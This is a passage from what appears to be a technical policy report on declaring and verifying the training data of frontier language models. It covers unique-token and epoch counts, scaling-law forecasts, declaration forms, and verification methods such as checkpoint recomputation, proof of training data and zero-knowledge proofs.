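Forecasts from compute alone have the same problem. Liu's team trained models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixes with repeated text, and fitted an ordinary curve of loss against compute. It described those models well but predicted too low a loss for larger ones, up to 7 billion parameters. They then replaced compute with a measure of how much information the model had gained from each quality bucket:

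information = sum over buckets of f × U × log D × (1 − e^(−λR/log D))

U is the number of unique tokens drawn from the bucket, R is the number of passes over them, and f is the value of a token in that bucket. D is the total number of tokens in the run. The constant λ grows with model size, so a larger model learns more from the first pass over a text and less from later ones. A second formula converts information into loss:

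L = 3.7373 × information^(−0.0441)

With the constants from the small models, this predicted the loss for mixes and sizes outside the fit with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%.

Those errors are less impressive than they sound. The exponent is so small that a 0.96% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 24% in information (own arithmetic). For 25 new mixes at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was only 0.76. The team also calculated the loss as an average from scores on five tests. The result still supports asking for unique tokens and passes for each source, because those inputs corrected a forecast that was consistently too optimistic.

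### What each figure would settle

The documentation list that Erben's team recommend in an annex comes closest to a set of fields for a declaration. It covers chips and their utilisation, the method of estimating compute, the training time, and the model's architecture, including the parameter count. It has no entry for unique tokens, epochs or deduplication, although the main text recommends documenting token counts and other statistics on the training data. The assessment below rests on the scaling results rather than an existing proposal for these fields.

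The parameter count shows how the developer split its compute between model size and training tokens. A model with a quarter of run A's parameters, trained on four times as many fresh tokens, would use the same FLOP. Under the refitted one-pass law, its loss would be about 14% further above the floor, which is roughly the effect of halving the compute (own arithmetic). For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer should give both the active and total parameter counts, since nobody knows which one determines the harm from repetition.

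A reader can in principle calculate total tokens from the FLOP and the active parameters, but a direct figure is much more reliable. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates based on chip use and those based on parameters and tokens can differ by a factor of two. If run B's developer estimated compute from its chips, a reader could calculate anywhere from two to eight epochs (own arithmetic). Declaring the total also keeps readers from confusing the size of a corpus with the amount of text a model processed, a common mistake, but it doesn't show how much of that text was new.

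Unique tokens fill this gap and add more than any other single figure. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, criticise the one-pass law for treating total and unique examples as the same thing. Their replacement keeps the two separate:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and E is the loss floor, as in the one-pass law. The three terms of h stand for too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting to a limited corpus. The paper tested the law on four sets of its own experiments, covering images, physics and text, and on five published sets of language-model runs, including the 2023 repetition runs. Each test held back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. The new law had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests.

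The law needs only N, D and U, which a declaration could easily include. But its eight constants depend on the type of model, the data and the training settings, so a reader can't take them from one developer's runs and apply them to another's. The law also predicts the lowest loss reached at any point in training, so a developer who trained past that point and released the final version would have a worse model than predicted.

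The unique token count also doesn't show which parts of the corpus the developer repeated. In the mix with the most high-quality text, Liu and colleagues took 80% of the tokens from the top 5% of the corpus, so the model processed that text 16 times. The average was about 4.3 passes (own arithmetic), close to run B's four. The team had put the copies into the dataset before training and needed only one pass over it, so a developer who trained this way could truthfully declare one epoch.

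An epoch count per source would deal with this if everyone calculates it as the tokens processed from the source divided by the unique tokens in it. The declaration would also need each source's share of training, because twenty passes over a German corpus that supplies 2% of the tokens can be the best choice, while twenty passes over all the data would probably do the model serious harm.

Developers could still hide heavy repetition by defining sources broadly, because a small, heavily repeated pool hardly changes the average of a much larger web collection. Requiring a separate entry for any text that the model processed more than, say, ten times would prevent this. Epoch counts also leave out weight decay and the order of repeats. Chai and Xiong ask researchers who publish scaling studies to report how they arranged their repeats along with the counts, and a developer could do this in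 a sentence.

These counts are hard to interpret without the deduplication method and threshold. Liu's team started with 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and removed near copies across all of them, which left 3.7 trillion. A developer who skipped this step and trained once on all 15 trillion tokens could declare one epoch, but counting only the 3.7 trillion as unique would give about four.

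A reader who knows the deduplication rule can interpret a count but cannot convert it to another rule without processing the corpus again. Regulators would do better to set one rule for everyone, such as removing near copies above a similarity of 0.8 across the whole corpus. Translations and other texts with the same meaning but different wording would still count as unique.

The share of derived tokens is the fraction of "unique" tokens that are paraphrases or other text made from existing documents. It would distinguish run C, which trained on three paraphrases of every document, from run A. It doesn't measure how useful the derived tokens are, which depends partly on the model that wrote them, so the developer should also name that model. Erben's team point out that it is hard to find synthetic text in a dataset and to guess which model wrote it. The figure can therefore only cover text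 that the developer generated itself or knowingly acquired, and machine-written pages from the web will count as non-derived.

### A short form and a full form

Many developers could state that they stayed within set limits instead of giving exact counts. A short form might contain the following lines, filled in for run B.

| Line | Entry for run B |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
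| Epochs for the most repeated source | No more than 5 |
| Unique tokens per parameter, for the whole corpus | At least 4 |
| Deduplication rule behind both counts | No near copies above a similarity of 0.8, across the whole corpus |
| Paraphrases and other derived text | None, or counted as repeats of the original |

The five-epoch limit is based on evidence that, at ordinary ratios of text to parameters, repetition needs only a minor correction up to about that point. The third line guards against a very large model trained on little text. With both limits, z (extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter) can't exceed 1 if the developer repeats its whole corpus evenly. Under Chai and Xiong's law, the excess loss at z = 1 is about 0.02 bits per byte.

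A reader of the short form could estimate run B's useful compute at 0.7 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic). The lower figure assumes five epochs in which each repeated token is worth half a fresh one. With only the FLOP figure, the reader's low estimate would fall below 0.08 × 10^26, because the run could have been like run S.

The Loopie models seem to meet both limits in their main training stage, with four epochs and, for the larger model, about 28 unique tokens per parameter. The language model in the European Commission's example, with 164 epochs, clearly does not. A developer who repeated a small German corpus 20 times among fresh English text would also exceed the epoch limit, although the resulting model might be excellent. A developer who exceeds a limit should therefore only have to complete the full form.

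The full form would give exact figures. Run B's developer would state 1 trillion parameters, all active, and the same compute and deduplication rule as in the short form, then list its sources. The worked example doesn't specify any sources, so the split in this table is invented.

| Source | Unique tokens | Epochs | Total tokens | Derived tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 trillion | 4 | 16 trillion | 0% |
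| Computer code | 0.6 trillion | 4 | 2.4 trillion | 0% |
| Books and papers | 0.3 trillion | 4 | 1.2 trillion | 0% |
| Reference works | 0.1 trillion | 4 | 0.4 trillion | 0% |
| Whole corpus | 5 trillion | 4 | 20 trillion | 0% |

For run B, the full form narrows the estimate to between 0.75 and 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP. This is only a modest improvement on the short form, and most of it comes from the last row, because the developer repeated every source equally.

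The rows for individual sources matter more when repetition is uneven. Suppose another developer has the same corpus but makes three passes over the web pages and eight over everything else. Like run B, it processes 20 trillion tokens, so the two runs have the same FLOP, unique tokens and average epoch count. Only the table shows the eight passes over code. In experiments by Li and colleagues, loss on code was lowest at fewer than five passes, so this model may be worse at programming than run B's. This prediction is weak because Li and colleagues' models trained on far more text per parameter and the rest of their text was not repeated.

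For run S, the full form would show sixteen epochs over 1.25 trillion tokens. A treaty partner would then know not to take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at face value, but couldn't make a precise estimate without the weight decay. Testing the model would help more than further detail about its tokens.

The full form would reveal more confidential information than the short form, which gives only limits. Erben and colleagues note that developers may consider dataset sizes and architecture proprietary, and a table by source would also show how a developer mixes its data. A reasonable compromise would be to rely on compute alone for a fixed threshold and use the short form when governments or regulators compare models. Developers would need to provide the full form only if they exceed the short form's limits or if someone has to forecast the model's performance before testing it.

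## Whether unique-token and epoch claims can be checked

Inspectors can already estimate from chip records how much computing a training run took. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing this estimate with one calculated from the model's parameters and tokens, and treating agreement as support for a declaration. They add that a company renting out the chips might be able to confirm the amount of computing without seeing the developer's confidential information.

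Dividing the FLOP by 6N gives the total tokens, D, but neither estimate shows how D splits into unique tokens (U) and epochs (R). Runs A, B and S made one, four and sixteen passes to reach the same 20 trillion tokens, and all three would leave the same chip records.

### Who gains from a false split

A state that wants its rivals to underestimate its model would overstate repetition. If run A's developer declared run S's token counts, a reader who corrected for repetition would value run A at a quarter of its compute or less. A state that wants to look stronger, perhaps to deter a rival or to bargain, would understate repetition and declare a run like S as if it were A.

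Developers have a reason to overstate repetition if a regulator discounts repeated tokens, and to understate it if a short form has an epoch limit. A threshold based on FLOP alone gives them no reason to do either, because the split between unique and repeated tokens doesn't affect the result.

### Recomputing part of a training run

The most direct check is to examine a record of the training run and recompute part of the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for this. At random times, a chip's built-in software would briefly pause it and store a hash of the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, with the training settings, the batches of text in the order the model processed them, and copies of the weights saved along the way (checkpoints). Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips,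 read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript of the run that produced those weights.

One of Shavit's examples is a projected model with 1 trillion parameters and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the same as run B. If the owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 60 a year to have a 90% chance of finding evidence of such a run within 30 days of its end. If the owner has 10 million chips, they would need to examine about 6,000 a year. These figures assume that each chip saves a copy about once every ten days.

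Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much compute as the original training, and small hardware differences would stop the results from matching exactly. Inspectors would instead choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them on the declared text, and check that they end up close to the recorded weights. To protect trade secrets, the developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, and later supply the text and weights on an isolated cluster of chips that both sides trust.

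The full transcript shows how often each text appears, and the recomputed segments show whether the developer used the text it listed. Suppose run B's developer declared one epoch over 20 trillion tokens. The model would never have trained on three quarters of the declared text, so five randomly chosen segments would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one false one (own arithmetic). If only 5% of the segments were false, inspectors would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding one, but a lie that small would hardly change a capability estimate.

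This calculation assumes that recomputation always exposes a false segment, but researchers have not proved this. Shavit describes the existing methods as heuristic and leaves a provably secure and efficient method to future work. Many chips already in use lack the security features that the system needs.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also from 2023, define the goal more precisely. A proof of training data is a procedure by which a developer convinces an inspector that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. With high probability, the inspector must accept a true account and reject any false account that someone could feasibly construct. They do not claim to have a method that provably does this, but they offer several practical checks and test them on known kinds of false account.

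One check commits the developer to a dataset before training. The developer hashes every text, then hashes the combined list with a random number, and the result determines the starting weights and the order of the texts. This order can cover several epochs. Changing one character in one text gives a completely different order, so after training, the developer can't easily find another dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The inspector needs only the hashes to confirm the order.

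Another check relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of a text as the average loss on held-out texts minus the loss on that text. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. Memorisation of each training segment was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it.

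The inspector can use this to limit how much of a segment the developer could have skipped. For each text, they calculate how much memorisation rose between two checkpoints, and find the level below which the lowest 10% of held-out texts fall. If the model trained on the whole segment, far fewer than 10% of its texts should be below that level. The limit is

maximum share skipped ≈ share of the segment's texts below the level / share of held-out texts below the level

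If 4% of the segment's texts are below the level, the developer could have skipped at most about 40% of the segment (own arithmetic). In the team's experiments, the test distinguished complete training from runs that skipped as little as 5% of a segment, although it checked only 1% of the texts. A high limit doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, so the inspector would rerun that segment to check.

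The new checks use about 1.3% of the original training compute, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for run B (own arithmetic). Rerunning suspicious segments takes additional compute.

A verifier can look for a false epoch count by testing whether memorisation rises again after each declared pass. If run A's developer falsely claimed four passes over 5 trillion tokens, the text listed for the later passes should show no new rise, because the model was training on other text at the time. Most of the team's GPT-2 runs covered just under one epoch, but one made two passes in different random orders, and the effect appeared in both. The team cautions that the tests may need adjusting for models trained for many epochs on less data. The method is therefore least tested on runs like S, where a false epoch count would matter most.

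The effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, which is encouraging for frontier runs, but it seemed weaker near the end of training. The checks also can't reliably detect small amounts of undeclared text, and they don't cover reinforcement learning, because its data doesn't exist before training starts.

### Counting distinct chunks

An inspector who has a hash of every text can also count the unique texts. The developer would cut each document into chunks of, say, 1,000 tokens by an agreed rule and hash each chunk. It would then hash the hashes in pairs and repeat this with the results until one hash, called a Merkle root, is left. Depositing the root with the regulator before training commits the developer to the whole list of chunks, since changing any chunk would change the root.

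The inspector can then sort the list and count the different hashes to get U, and count how often each chunk appears in the training order to get R. If the developer labels the sources, the inspector can get R for each one separately. For run B, the list would have 5 billion entries and take up about 160 gigabytes with 32-byte hashes (own arithmetic), which fits on an ordinary drive. The inspector would also ask for the text behind a random sample of hashes, to check that it exists and matches them.

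This count would reveal copies that a developer added to its dataset before training. For the mix that Liu and colleagues built, the sorted list would contain 16 copies of each hash from the best text.

Understating repetition would also become harder. Run B's developer would have to produce 15 trillion more tokens of distinct text to support a claim of one epoch, and if it had that much good text, it would probably have trained on it.

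The count covers only exact copies, so run C, with its three paraphrases of every document, would be counted as having 20 trillion unique tokens. To count near copies, the inspector would need access to the text itself or to MinHash signatures calculated from it.

Hashes also reveal information about the training data. Anyone can check whether the developer used a public web page by hashing the page and looking for the result in the list, so developers would probably insist on doing the count on a trusted cluster.

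### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. A treaty partner could use one to confirm the token counts in a training declaration without access to the text or the model. Earlier analyses concluded that such proofs were impractical for frontier training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could make them practical.

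In this design, the developer commits to its dataset, starting weights and model architecture before training. During training, it publishes hashes of each step's intermediate results, while a separate device hashes the data travelling between servers. The auditor later picks steps and positions at random, and the developer reruns those calculations and generates a proof that they match the published hashes. Each proof can also update a running total, such as FLOP or tokens, and show that the total is still within a declared limit.

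The committed dataset and a declared shuffling rule determine which texts belong in each step, so the auditor can check whether the developer used text from outside the dataset. If a run used α times as much data as the developer declared, the chance of finding this with Q random checks is

1 − α^(−Q)

If run A's developer claimed run B's corpus, it would be using four times as much text as it declared, and four checks would have a 99.6% chance of detecting this (own arithmetic). If it used only 10% more data than declared, a 99% chance of detection would require 49 checks.

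The token counter gives D. To establish U, the developer must also prove that no chunk in the dataset appears twice. The developer could do this by listing the chunks' hashes in increasing order and proving that each is larger than the one before, without revealing any of them. This again rules out only exact copies.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost 2–10% more. Most of the increase comes from making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable, which added 1.6–8.2% in tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The other costs are estimates, including about 0.3% of the training budget for generating the proofs.

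The design is still a research plan with thirteen open problems. According to the paper, no earlier work had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The team call producing one the riskiest step, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it proved impossible. They estimate a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

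### Evidence from the finished model

An inspector without training records could look for signs of repetition in the model itself. Repetition tends to widen the gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on text it trained on. But consecutive replay nearly closed this gap in Chai and Xiong's runs, so its size depends on how the developer arranged the repeats as well as how many there were.

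The gap also depends on the type of text. In Chai and Xiong's runs on each of seven sources, it grew faster between 1 and 16 epochs where word frequencies were more predictable (correlation 0.91). A given gap could therefore mean fewer epochs on computer code or more on books. Chai and Xiong also trained their models without weight decay, so an inspector can't use their results to estimate how large a gap to expect from a developer who used it.

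A large gap is reasonable evidence that a model processed the text many times, but a small gap doesn't rule this out. To measure the gap, an inspector also needs to know which texts the model trained on. If the inspector has checkpoints as well, the tests by Choi and colleagues provide better evidence because they compare different stages of the same run.

### Which figures an inspector could confirm

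The table applies these methods to the main figures in a declaration. "Now" means a regulator with legal power to demand records could check the figure with existing methods.

| Figure | What an inspector would need | Could they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP and total tokens | Chip records and the parameter count | Now, roughly |
| Unique tokens, not counting exact copies | Hashes of the whole corpus, sample texts and checkpoints | With data access |
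| Epochs for each source | The same, plus the training order and source labels | With data access |
| Removal of near copies | The whole corpus, or MinHash signatures and sample texts | With data access |
| Paraphrases the developer made | Records of how it generated them | Partly, with data access |
| Machine-written text from the web | A reliable way to recognise it | No |
| Texts with the same meaning | An agreed definition and a way to find them | No |

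To check deduplication, an inspector has to compare each sampled document with the whole corpus, not just with the rest of the sample. If every document had one duplicate and the inspector sampled 1% of the documents, only about one in a hundred sampled documents would have its duplicate in the sample too (own arithmetic).

Chip records might help an inspector detect paraphrases if the developer wrote them with a model as large as run C's, because the extra compute might be noticeable. A small model would add far too little compute to notice.

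Treaty partners have a harder task than domestic regulators, because neither side can compel the other to hand over data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. One of its proposals requires special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. The main political difficulty is that the openness needed to show compliance may make a state feel less secure. A full list of training text would be particularly sensitive if a military or intelligence agency had trained the model.

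Developers can prepare for some of these checks before any treaty exists. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help each other check them. A hash commits a developer to its dataset only if it is made before training starts, so developers can't add this commitment to a finished run.
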